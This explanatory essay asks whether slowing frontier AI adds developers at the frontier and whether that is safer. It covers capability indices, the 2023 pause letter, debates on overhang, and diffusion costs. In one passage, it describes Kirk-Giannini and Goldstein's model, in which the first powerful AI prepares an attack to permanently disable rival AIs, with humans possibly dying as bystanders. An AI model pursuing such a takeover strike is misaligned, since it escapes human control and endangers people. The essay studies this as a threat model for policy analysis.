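# Does slowing frontier AI development put more developers at the frontier, and is that safer?

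## What it means for several developers to reach the frontier together

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some of the companies' own staff have proposed slowing this work, mostly to allow more time to make the systems safe. A common reply is that followers would use the delay to catch up, so several companies and countries would reach very powerful AI at about the same time, instead of one or two getting there first. People who accept that prediction disagree about whether this would be safer. Some expect rivals at the same level to restrain one another, while others expect them to race, cut corners on safety and perhaps fight.

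The reply raises two separate questions. The first is whether delay brings more developers to the frontier, and the second is whether that makes the world safer or more dangerous. Three more companies at the frontier would be a harm of delay if crowding is dangerous, but a benefit if rivals restrain one another. Even if crowding is dangerous, that alone is not an objection to any particular slowdown, because some slowdowns hold followers back and leave fewer developers at the frontier.

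In a draft paper on the likely number of superintelligences (AIs that greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every domain), the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that several would be safer than one. They then build a model of what makes several likely. The model does not depend on their judgment about safety, so they tell readers who think one is safer to reverse every recommendation.

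Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's safety argument supposes that any new AI of this kind has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values. With a single AI, humanity has roughly a one-in-ten chance of a good outcome. With a large population, about a tenth of the AIs are on humanity's side, and even a weak party can have influence as a member of a coalition. This arithmetic holds only if the chances are independent, and AIs that similar companies train with similar methods could easily all go wrong in the same way. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that lasting conflict between the AIs could reverse their conclusion, since humans might die as bystanders.

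### Frontier, gap and lead

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. The developer at the frontier is the leader, and the others are followers. The distance between them can be measured in capability or in time. The capability gap is the difference in capability between the leader and a follower on a given date. The lead is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. A gap of 6 units is a six-month lead if the follower gains 1 unit a month, and a one-year lead if it gains half a unit a month.

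A situation is multipolar when several developers or states are at or near the frontier, and unipolar when one is far ahead of the rest. AI may later go through a transition, a period in which it moves from roughly human-level at research to far beyond human ability. People also use the two words for how many actors hold power through AI after that transition, whether those are states, companies or the AI systems themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count the AI systems that remain after the transition.

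The two counts can differ in either direction. Ten companies might enter the transition within weeks of one another, but only one might end up dominant. This could happen through an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing AI research speeds up progress so much that a small lead becomes a huge one. Conversely, a single developer might sell its system to forty governments.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein connect the two counts through time. In their model the first sufficiently powerful AI prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rivals, and the second, starting some way behind, prepares a defence. A single AI prevails if

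attack time < lag time + defence time.

If the average times are 30 for the attack, 15 for the lag and 3 for the defence, in any unit, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 per cent. If they are 6, 60 and 3, it is close to 100 per cent. A shorter lag therefore makes it more likely that several powers survive, but arriving together does not guarantee it. If a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, the first mover wins even against a rival that started on the same day. The draft provisionally argues, from research on cybersecurity, that the defence is more likely to take longer. However, the model assumes that the first AI strikes as soon as it can, which an AI under firm human control might never do.

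### Counting the developers near the frontier

Only the count before the transition can be measured today. The best public measure is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, which combines each model's scores on many tests into one number. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the scale is arbitrary, and the institute chose to set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The scale is also linear, so a 10-point step should be equally impressive anywhere on it. When the index launched, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the METR time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes about half the time.

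For questions of strategy, measuring a lead in months is more useful than measuring it in points. On Epoch AI's trend line, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.17 points a month. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, five points above the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the trend's pace, the frontier takes a little over four months to rise five points. That equals Anthropic's lead over OpenAI only if OpenAI improves at the same pace.

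We can use the same arithmetic to count the developers at the frontier from a table of scores. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. The table below uses each developer's highest-scoring model and includes the leader in the count.

| Distance behind the best score | In points | Developers within it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
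| 6 months | 7 | 6 (also Moonshot, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, xAI) |
| 12 months | 14 | 10 (also DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai, Thinking Machines) |

Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and the rest are American or American-owned. Whether the frontier includes two companies or many depends on the cut-off. DeepSeek and Meta each miss the six-month line by about a week, but the scores are much less precise than that. The 90 per cent interval for Moonshot's Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which is about four months of progress. Still, no developer has kept the top place for long. Globaia, which charts the same index, counts 12 changes of record-holder since GPT-4 in March 2023, or roughly one every four months.

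Expressing gaps in months also assumes a steady pace, but the pace has varied. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that frontier scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after. At 8 points a year, November's 5-point gap would have been seven and a half months. The pace may be changing again. The trend line put the frontier at about 168 for mid-November, and a score of 174 was at the very top of the 90 per cent range. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that evaluators thought Anthropic's pace had doubled. If the pace on the index also doubled, 5 points would equal about two months.

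Unreleased models are a bigger problem, because the index covers only what companies have released, which can be some way behind what they have. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's engineers were using the new models for software work before the release on 9 November. Linford describes a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove an 18-year-old conjecture in quantum computing. The four-month figure also soon went out of date. Later in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). OpenAI was therefore presumably weeks behind at most when the index showed it four months behind.

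A single overall score can also obscure which developer leads in which area. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when Astra took the overall record, it scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, three points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Someone worried about AI speeding up AI research might care more about the software score, on which OpenAI trailed. Lee gave Astra an overall score of 166, which later became 169 because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in. Comparing November's 174 with the original 166 would give a gap of nearly seven months instead of four.

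Some followers may be further behind than they look. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, tune them more aggressively to the tests. Highly specialised models, however, can score low on the index and still be very capable in their own field. Even the top scores need careful interpretation, since neither of November's two leaders met the standard Hong set for an employee on real tasks from the institute's own work.

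### Four kinds of slowdown

A developer's speed depends partly on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* says the US has about ten times as much compute as China, giving it a lead of about seven months. Speed also depends on algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a given capability requires. Methods improve, so a follower can often reach last year's frontier with fewer chips than the leader needed.

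Followers also get help from the leader, intended or not. They can build on open-weight models or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Diffusion is the general term for the spread of a capability from its first developer to others.

A slowdown can act on any of these, and it can act on different people. Suppose a leader and a follower each advance 1 unit a month and stand 6 units apart. After *t* months the gap is 6 + (leader's speed − follower's speed) × *t*, and the lead is the gap divided by the follower's speed. Halving a speed, or capping it, then gives quite different results after a year:

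| Slowdown | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Gap after 12 months | Lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 6 units | 6 months |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 units | 12 months |
| Leader-only | 0.5 | 1 | none | none |
| Follower-only | 1 | 0.5 | 12 units | 24 months |
| Ceiling at the leader's level | 0 | 1 until level | none (closed after 6 months) | none |

While a uniform slowdown halves every developer's speed, the gap stays at 6 units, but the lead doubles from 6 months to 12 because the follower has to cover the same distance at half the speed. If every developer in the September data had dropped to half speed, six months of progress would have been worth 3.5 points instead of 7. The number of developers within six months of the best score would then have fallen from six to two, even though the models were the same.

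If only the leader slows down, the follower gains half a unit a month and catches up in 12 months. It reaches the leader's starting point after 6 months, but by then the leader has moved 3 units further. If only the follower slows down, the gap widens by half a unit a month.

A ceiling is a limit on capability or training that nobody may exceed. If it is set at the leader's level, it stops only the leader on the day it takes effect, while the follower continues at full speed and catches up in 6 months. On the September figures, a ceiling at 162.5 that held for a year would have left all ten developers in the last row of the earlier table exactly level, provided each kept up the frontier's old pace. The other way of slowing down leaves two developers within six months of the front. A limit on training compute would restrict capability less tightly than a direct limit on capability, because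 better algorithms keep increasing what developers can do with the permitted compute.

With diffusion, the follower's speed depends on the leader, which the example ignores. Suppose half of the follower's 1 unit a month comes from its own research and half from copying, and that copying slows in proportion as the gap shrinks, because there is less left to copy. If the leader's speed halves, the follower is still about 2.2 units behind after 12 months, instead of level, and the gap closes more and more slowly.

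A uniform slowdown changes more. If both developers' research speed is halved and copying is left unrestricted, the gap shrinks from 6 units to 3, while the lead eventually returns to 6 months. A rule that slows all research equally can therefore still bring followers closer in capability if it doesn't limit copying. How much of a follower's progress comes from copying is an important empirical question.

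It isn't always obvious which kind of slowdown a proposal would produce. A ban on exporting advanced chips is follower-only if the followers are abroad. A company that holds back its own research while it is ahead creates a leader-only slowdown, even if it hopes others will do the same. A national law has much the same effect when the leaders are in that country and the followers aren't. Pacing, which means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed without stopping it, could be uniform or leader-only depending on who signs up. How a proposal affects the number of developers at the frontier therefore depends on whom it slows and whether it also slows copying.

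## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

The best-known attempt to slow frontier AI failed. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules. Other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue.

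Within a week, more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023). By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. Neither the companies nor any government paused development. The letter started a long argument among people who already thought AI was dangerous, and in September 2023 some of them held an organised debate on pausing. The blogger Scott Alexander, summarising the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, wrote that the organisers could not find one participant willing to defend the plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter.

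### Spending the lead

The letter addressed every developer, but in effect it proposed a limit at the level of GPT-4. Very few developers had reached that level by March 2023, so the rest could have kept training models up to it.

Critics objected that the pause would use up the leaders' lead. A developer that is 18 months ahead can stop for up to 18 months and still be in front, if its followers don't speed up. Alexander adds that the companies most worried about safety are also the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one would mainly hold back the most careful companies.

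The Future of Life Institute replied in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that six months is too short for others to catch up. That is true of a follower two years behind, which would still be 18 months behind when the pause ended, but not of one three months behind. The reply also covers only a pause of exactly six months, whereas the letter asked for at least six, and the institute conceded on the same page that the governance measures it wanted would take longer.

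Alexander reports that most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If so, the pause would have gained little time for safety, which was another common criticism of it. But it would also have done little to reduce the leaders' advantage, which undercuts the objection about their lead.

### Stein-Perlman's scenarios

Zach Stein-Perlman of the research group AI Impacts, who took part in the September debate, compared several possible slowdowns and judged each one. He assumed that dangerous AI will arrive eventually and that time is most valuable just before it does. During this period, which he called crunch time, researchers can study nearly dangerous models and understand the problem better.

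In his simplest case, all dangerous AI slows down equally, as if by magic. He thought this would be great because it would delay the danger and lengthen crunch time with almost no downside.

Stein-Perlman called it bad for one cautious leading company to slow down alone and immediately. The other companies would carry on, so the delay would be slight. The cautious company would no longer be at the frontier, and less careful companies would build the systems that matter most. It would also lose the option of staying in front for now and slowing down later.

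He also thought it would be bad for all the leading companies to agree to slow down immediately. Such an agreement would delay dangerous AI, but it would also shrink their lead over everyone else. Once dangerous AI was close, they couldn't slow down again without being overtaken by companies outside the agreement.

If the same companies make the same agreement during crunch time, the verdict is that this would be great, because they would be using their lead when each month is worth most. Ideally, they would hold back until waiting is as risky as going ahead.

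Stein-Perlman applied the same reasoning to governments. He judged an immediate US moratorium bad. A short one, he thought, would delay dangerous AI only slightly, make progress faster for a while afterwards, and increase the number of leading companies, especially outside the US. A long one would eventually let companies beyond the reach of US law take over the frontier. He rated strong, lasting US regulation as good unless it also let those companies take over, and a strong global treaty as great unless it collapsed.

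He had several reasons for not wanting more companies near the frontier. A company with a small lead can't slow down much without losing it. Companies also seem to speed up when they have competitors, although he called this effect poorly understood. Agreements are probably harder to reach among many companies, and easier when the leaders are all in one country. He also thought the world had been lucky with the leaders of 2023, since Google DeepMind, OpenAI and perhaps Anthropic took safety fairly seriously, and newcomers would probably be worse.

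The argument from luck depends on trusting three companies as they were at one moment, so readers who trust them less will find it weak. In the same debate, Quintin Pope argued that the biggest threat from AI is the concentration of power. He would support regulation that helps small developers catch up with big ones. He could accept Stein-Perlman's forecast that an early pause would increase the number of leading developers, and see that as a reason to pause.

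The forecast is also open to doubt, because followers who copy from the leaders would slow down too. Stein-Perlman himself noted that companies learn from one another's published research, released models and leaks. One commenter on his analysis added that much of the practical knowledge needed to run giant training clusters comes from running them, and that a leading company that shut itself down over safety might change what governments were willing to do. Nobody in the exchange estimated the size of these effects, so the conclusion about a lone cautious company is less certain than it seems.

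### Compute overhang

The other main objection is that AI capabilities might jump when a pause ends. While training is on hold, chipmakers keep producing better and cheaper chips, and researchers may keep finding more efficient methods. This creates a compute overhang, meaning that developers could quickly build much more capable systems once the pause ended. They might then have less time to find faults in intermediate models than if progress had been gradual.

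A commenter on the essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated how much the effective computing available for a training run could grow over a three-year pause on the largest runs. Three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, would give 64 times as much computing for the same money. If algorithms improved as fast, the effective gain would be 64 × 64, or 4,096 times. If developers were also willing to double their spending every year, the gain would be eight times larger still, or about 32,000 times.

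An overhang could also add developers. Another commenter pointed out that new companies could use the pause to learn what the leaders already knew, and then race them when it ended. By then, a rich latecomer with plenty of chips might do as well as a company that had been ahead for years. Karnofsky (2023) similarly worried in *We're Not Ready* that if a ban covered large training runs but not chips or algorithms, progress after it ended might be extraordinarily fast, with a more intense international race.

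However, the overhang objection and the objection about spending the lead partly exclude each other. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman describes two simple models of a leading developer that stops and later resumes. In one, it springs back to where it would have been without the pause. There is a jump, but the developer hasn't lost its lead. In the other, it resumes at its old speed from where it stopped, so it has lost the time but there is no jump. He expects the truth to lie somewhere in between. If a developer pauses for *T* months and immediately recovers a share *c* of the missed progress, then

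jump = *c* × *T*, and lead lost = (1 − *c*) × *T*.

If a developer pauses for six months and then makes up half of the missed progress at once, it jumps by three months' worth of progress and loses three months of lead. A critic therefore can't claim that the pause causes both a six-month jump and a six-month loss of lead. But this calculation assumes that one developer pauses while others continue. Under a common ceiling, followers who have caught up may also be able to jump, so the leaders could lose their lead and the world could still get sudden progress.

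*Against “argument from overhang risk”* disputes that the jump would be large, because a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that AI progress needs: chip research, chip factories, supporting software and new staff. Much of this work has to happen in sequence, so developers couldn't make up all the lost time at once. The commenter who did the three-year sum replied that people also buy these chips for video games and for running existing AI models, and that a pause on training wouldn't stop either use.

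AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress that found no good example of a pause with an outside cause followed by a rapid return to the old trend. The closest was the land speed record, which stood still from 1939 to 1947 and hardly moved until 1963. Cars with jet engines then broke it repeatedly for two years, without quite reaching the old trend. The Second World War had interrupted record attempts but driven the development of jet engines, and almost none of the demand for those engines came from racing cars.

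That case suggests we should expect an overhang when the missing input keeps improving for other customers. In 2023, whether AI chips would have kept improving depended on what a pause covered. A halt to all AI work would have hurt chipmakers badly, but the Future of Life Institute proposed halting only the largest training runs, which would have left them with many customers. Its proposal would therefore have been more likely to cause an overhang than a broader ban of the same length, although six months is little time for one to build up. The failure to find other cases is weak evidence, since few technologies have gone through a complete ban and then a complete repeal.

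### The case for pausing early

Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He made perhaps the strongest case for acting early. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause at once, and that the pause would cover chip production and algorithms as well as training. He argued that safety researchers could already learn a great deal from the models of 2023, which weakened the argument for waiting for better ones. Nobody could rule out that a slightly larger model would be dangerous. Companies also couldn't yet protect their models from theft, and a stolen model might become more dangerous as people found ways to improve it.

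Karnofsky was less sure about partial measures, but he thought a US moratorium on training beyond the current frontier would probably be good if the public broadly supported it. He thought so even if other countries had not joined and chips and algorithms kept improving, because the moratorium would signal to the world how serious the threat was. Stein-Perlman had judged an immediate US moratorium bad. They disagreed mainly about politics. Karnofsky hoped that one country's moratorium would lead to international enforcement, while Stein-Perlman expected a short one to lapse and a long one to drive the frontier abroad. Karnofsky had very low confidence in his view, and he opposed a moratorium by executive order that the next president would probably cancel.

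Other supporters of a pause said the leading companies were far enough ahead to pause. In *Am I taking crazy pills*, an online discussion from August 2023, the person who started it argued that this lead made the risk of more developers reaching the frontier a lesser worry. Stein-Perlman disagreed because he thought DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had only a small lead over Meta, Inflection and others.

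The claim that the leading developers could pause without losing their lead was more plausible for China than for rival American companies. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, presents an article in which Helen Toner called fears that US regulation would let China take the lead overblown. Chinese researchers who spoke to Toner and her co-authors put their country's language models at least two or three years behind. On that estimate, a six-month pause would have left the US at least 18 months ahead of China, though American companies might have ended up level with one another.

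One can also reply that a lead, however long, does nothing for safety if nobody uses it to slow down. Suppose a month of delay in crunch time is worth *k* times as much as a month now, and let *p* be the chance that the leaders still have the saved month by then and choose to use it. Saving the month is better only if *p* × *k* is greater than 1. If *k* is 5, *p* must be above 20 per cent. Alexander noted that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised to slow down when the time came, but he did not find all such promises equally believable.

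Later events count against a high value of *p*, because leads proved hard to keep. By September 2026, Google DeepMind, one of the three companies whose lead Stein-Perlman wanted to protect, was more than three months behind the best score. The leaders' position eroded without a pause, though a pause in 2023 might have eroded it even faster.

### Growth without a pause

Since no pause took place, the episode can't show whether a pause adds developers. The number of developers at the frontier grew after 2023 without one. If the companies had stopped for six months that year, the same growth would have looked like good evidence for Stein-Perlman's warning, even though much of it would have happened anyway. Attributing new developers to a future slowdown would require evidence that they reached the frontier sooner, or in greater numbers, than they would have without it.

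## How GPT-4-level ability spread to other developers

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. No pause followed, so the time other developers took to match it shows how fast a capability spreads when nobody slows down.

No other developer matched GPT-4 for most of a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index but a different scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60. Anthropic's Claude 2, released four months after GPT-4, scores 1.40. Anthropic passed GPT-4 only in March 2024, with Claude 3 Opus, which scores 1.67. Google had probably reached GPT-4's level a month earlier. The dates below are based mostly on developers' own published test results.

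| Developer | Model | Released | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini Ultra | February 2024 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 12 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 16 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | August 2024 | 17 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 21 |

OpenAI was the first developer to reach GPT-4-level ability, Google the second, Mistral the fifth and DeepSeek the eighth. With different tests, some of them would count as reaching it a few months earlier or later. Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model that was clearly as good as GPT-4. By the end of 2024, 18 organisations had models ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous answers. Voters reward a pleasant style as well as ability, so 18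 may be too high.

The same capability reached consumer machines within 21 months of GPT-4's launch, when Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024. Meta said this 70-billion-parameter model performed about as well as its 405-billion-parameter one. Stored at half a byte per parameter, the smaller model takes up 35 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an expensive laptop.

The first followers caught up while training was still expensive. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, more than the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ in outside estimates for GPT-4. Google, Anthropic and Meta could all pay for a run of that size in 2023, so their delay of 11 to 16 months probably reflects a lack of know-how and the time needed to build clusters and train models. Falling costs matter more for later developers.

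### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

By 2026, open-weight models trailed the frontier by much less than Llama 3.1 had. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days they took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Most other estimates are somewhat longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag, about four months, and gets 4.4 months from its own fit to METR's data on task length. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

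*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging the whole history by one fixed set of tests, because every test belongs to a particular period. It also says that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, DeepSeek's celebrated open model of January 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Models with similar test scores can therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

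In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) reported that the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. For this reason, Dborin, whose company Doubleword published the forecast, did not trust his own projection from one popular index, on which the lag was shrinking and would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Raschka found a lag of 93 days on that date.

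Some of the fall in lag times since 2024 also comes from faster progress at the frontier, which has moved almost twice as fast since April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. At the new pace, the same gaps in capability would take less time to cross, so Google's 11-month lag would shrink to about six months and Meta's 16-month lag to about eight and a half. The best open-weight models are now only three or four months behind, so they have probably gained on the frontier, but by less than the drop from 16 months suggests.

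### How the knowledge travelled

Published research used to be the most open way for AI capabilities to spread. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). The leading companies have since become much more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023).

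Releasing a model can help rivals even if the company explains nothing about it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that spends extra computing on reasoning before it answers. Researchers had long speculated that this would work, and o1 showed that it did. Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors then redirected their efforts toward a goal they knew was reachable. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1, and Meta in turn reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer R1.

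Employees who change companies bring knowledge that their former employers no longer publish. By 2023, according to Pilz and colleagues, efficiency improvements spread mainly in this way. People who had left other AI developers founded several of the followers in the table. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Mistral's came from Google DeepMind and Meta.

Distillation requires only access to the stronger model, not help from an insider. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. It is much cheaper than discovering everything independently, but it works best for abilities that the stronger model already has. It also makes a follower's progress look cheaper than it was, because the follower's training costs exclude the computing that went into the stronger model. Ho and colleagues therefore exclude distilled models when they estimate algorithmic efficiency.

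Cheaper chips help everyone who buys them. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning processors doubles about every two years. That alone would have cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $54 million by the time DeepSeek-V3 came out, and better algorithms reduced it far more.

### What a fixed capability costs over time

Ho and colleagues describe a model's capability *C* with a simple equation:

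*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*

Here *F* is the compute used in training, *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

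GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. The table applies the sixfold rate to that figure, first alone and then combined with a doubling of chip performance per dollar every two years.

| Years later | Better algorithms only | Better algorithms and cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $17 million | $12 million |
| 2 | $3 million | $1.4 million |
| 3 | $0.5 million | $0.2 million |

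DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. At the sixfold rate, matching the original GPT-4 at that date would have cost about $4 million without cheaper chips and $2 million with them. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so we would expect it to cost more, and the central estimate looks reasonable.

The uncertainty is still very large. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mostly because *k* is hard to estimate. Two of the three Llama families imply fourfold or fivefold gains a year, and the third implies twentyfold. At fiftyfold, a GPT-4-level run would have cost $40,000 after two years, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's bill.

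A single rate for everyone is probably also wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations 4 times as efficient. If most improvements are like this, smaller training runs benefit less from them, and a developer with $3 million gains less than the table suggests.

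The company that finds an improvement also benefits from it first. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. If that is right, a rival would have to spend more than Anthropic to train an equally capable model until the methods leak or somebody else finds them.

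### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. Under the access effect, a given capability needs less investment each year, so more developers can afford it. Under the performance effect, a given investment buys more capability each year, so the leader can reach higher capability without spending more.

Suppose that three developers can spend $100 million on a training run, ten can spend at least $17 million, and forty can spend at least $3 million. They all use the same algorithms, which improve enough each year to cut the cost of reaching a given level to a sixth. Only the richest three can reach today's frontier now, but ten will be able to reach it in a year and forty in two years. The richest three use the same improvements to advance by about 0.3 points a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, so the other 37 never catch up.

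A slowdown changes these numbers in different ways, depending on what it restricts. After two years, the example gives:

| Policy | Developers at today's frontier level or above | Developers at the frontier itself |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 40 | 3 |
| Ceiling at today's level | 40 | 40 |
| All algorithmic research at half speed | 10 | 3 |

The ceiling stops the performance effect but not the access effect. Pilz and colleagues were thinking of natural ceilings. For example, programs that read handwritten digits were already more than 99 per cent accurate in the early 2000s, and further gains hardly mattered. A legal ceiling would work the same way in their model, as long as the research that lowers costs continued.

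If research runs at half speed, only ten developers have reached today's level after two years, and the same three are still in front. Suppose a dangerous capability lies two years of normal progress beyond today's frontier. Three developers reach it whether that takes two years at full speed or four at half speed. The delay adds a developer only if somebody uses the extra time to raise $100 million. That could well happen, since investors and governments would have two more years to decide to spend the money. But the falling cost of today's capability would not by itself put anybody new at the frontier.

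The leading developers have also made it more expensive to stay at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and up to $100 million, about twenty times as much, on GPT-4. Meanwhile, the company Mosaic said it could reproduce GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the original price.

Events after GPT-4 fit this account fairly well. The first three developers to reach GPT-4's level were OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At least eight had matched it by the end of 2024, but the same three were ahead nearly two years later. Mantell and Stewart (October 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score and that Google was the closest it had been to the frontier since February.

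But the number of developers near the frontier did grow. In March 2023, no other developer was within six months of OpenAI's GPT-4. In September 2026, five developers were within six months of the leader's best score. Faster progress at the frontier explains part of this growth, as it does for open-weight models. Copying probably explains some of the rest.

The two counts also matter for different dangers. If a certain level of AI lets people design a dangerous virus, the risk depends on how many developers can reach that level, even if the leaders are far beyond it. Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to discover dangerous abilities first, which gives society some time to prepare before they spread. The leaders could use their better models for defence, such as finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Under a ceiling, the leaders would have no better model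 to use, although they could still run more copies of the one they had. In biotechnology, even a much better model may not help, because attack may be far easier than defence.

### Whether followers close in when the leader stops

Much of a follower's progress comes from the leader, whereas the invented example assumes that algorithms keep improving whatever the leader does. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too, so a leader who stopped might slow them down. Without o1, DeepSeek would have had less reason to commit to reasoning models in late 2024, and R1 would probably have come later.

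However, it matters what the leader stops doing. A company that halts training but keeps selling its best model still lets rivals study that model and train their own on its outputs. Its researchers can still move to competitors, and a halt might encourage some to leave. Followers could therefore keep copying until they had nearly caught up, and would lose this help mainly when they tried to go further. If the leader also stopped releasing models, followers would lose much of this help sooner.

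To go further, followers need their own research, and research needs computing. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains, software progress comes from having ideas and then running experiments to see which ones work. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

In this model, a follower with the leader's staff but a tenth of its research compute progresses at about 35 per cent of the leader's normal speed. If the leader paused with a six-month lead, the follower would need about 17 months to catch up through its own research. With half the leader's compute, it would need about eight months. The model's exponents are uncertain, and copying would shorten both times, but a pause is still a much bigger opportunity for a company of similar size to the leader than for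 a small one.

Few companies can match the leaders' spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Chip analyst Dylan Patel, in a 2026 podcast interview titled *Dylan Patel*, says Anthropic and OpenAI are on course to control most of the world's usable computing within a few years, because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. If so, the number of serious followers could fall even without any policy.

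The training runs are surprisingly small. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. That is less than five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. At GPT-4's reported price per operation, and with chips improving at the usual rate, a run of that size might cost about $150 million, which dozens of companies and many governments could afford.

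This seems to make catching up easier. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) calls the disclosure bad news for treaties that would slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If frontier models need so little computing power, unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to train them, or may be already. Another commenter replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, and that the strongest may have used more.

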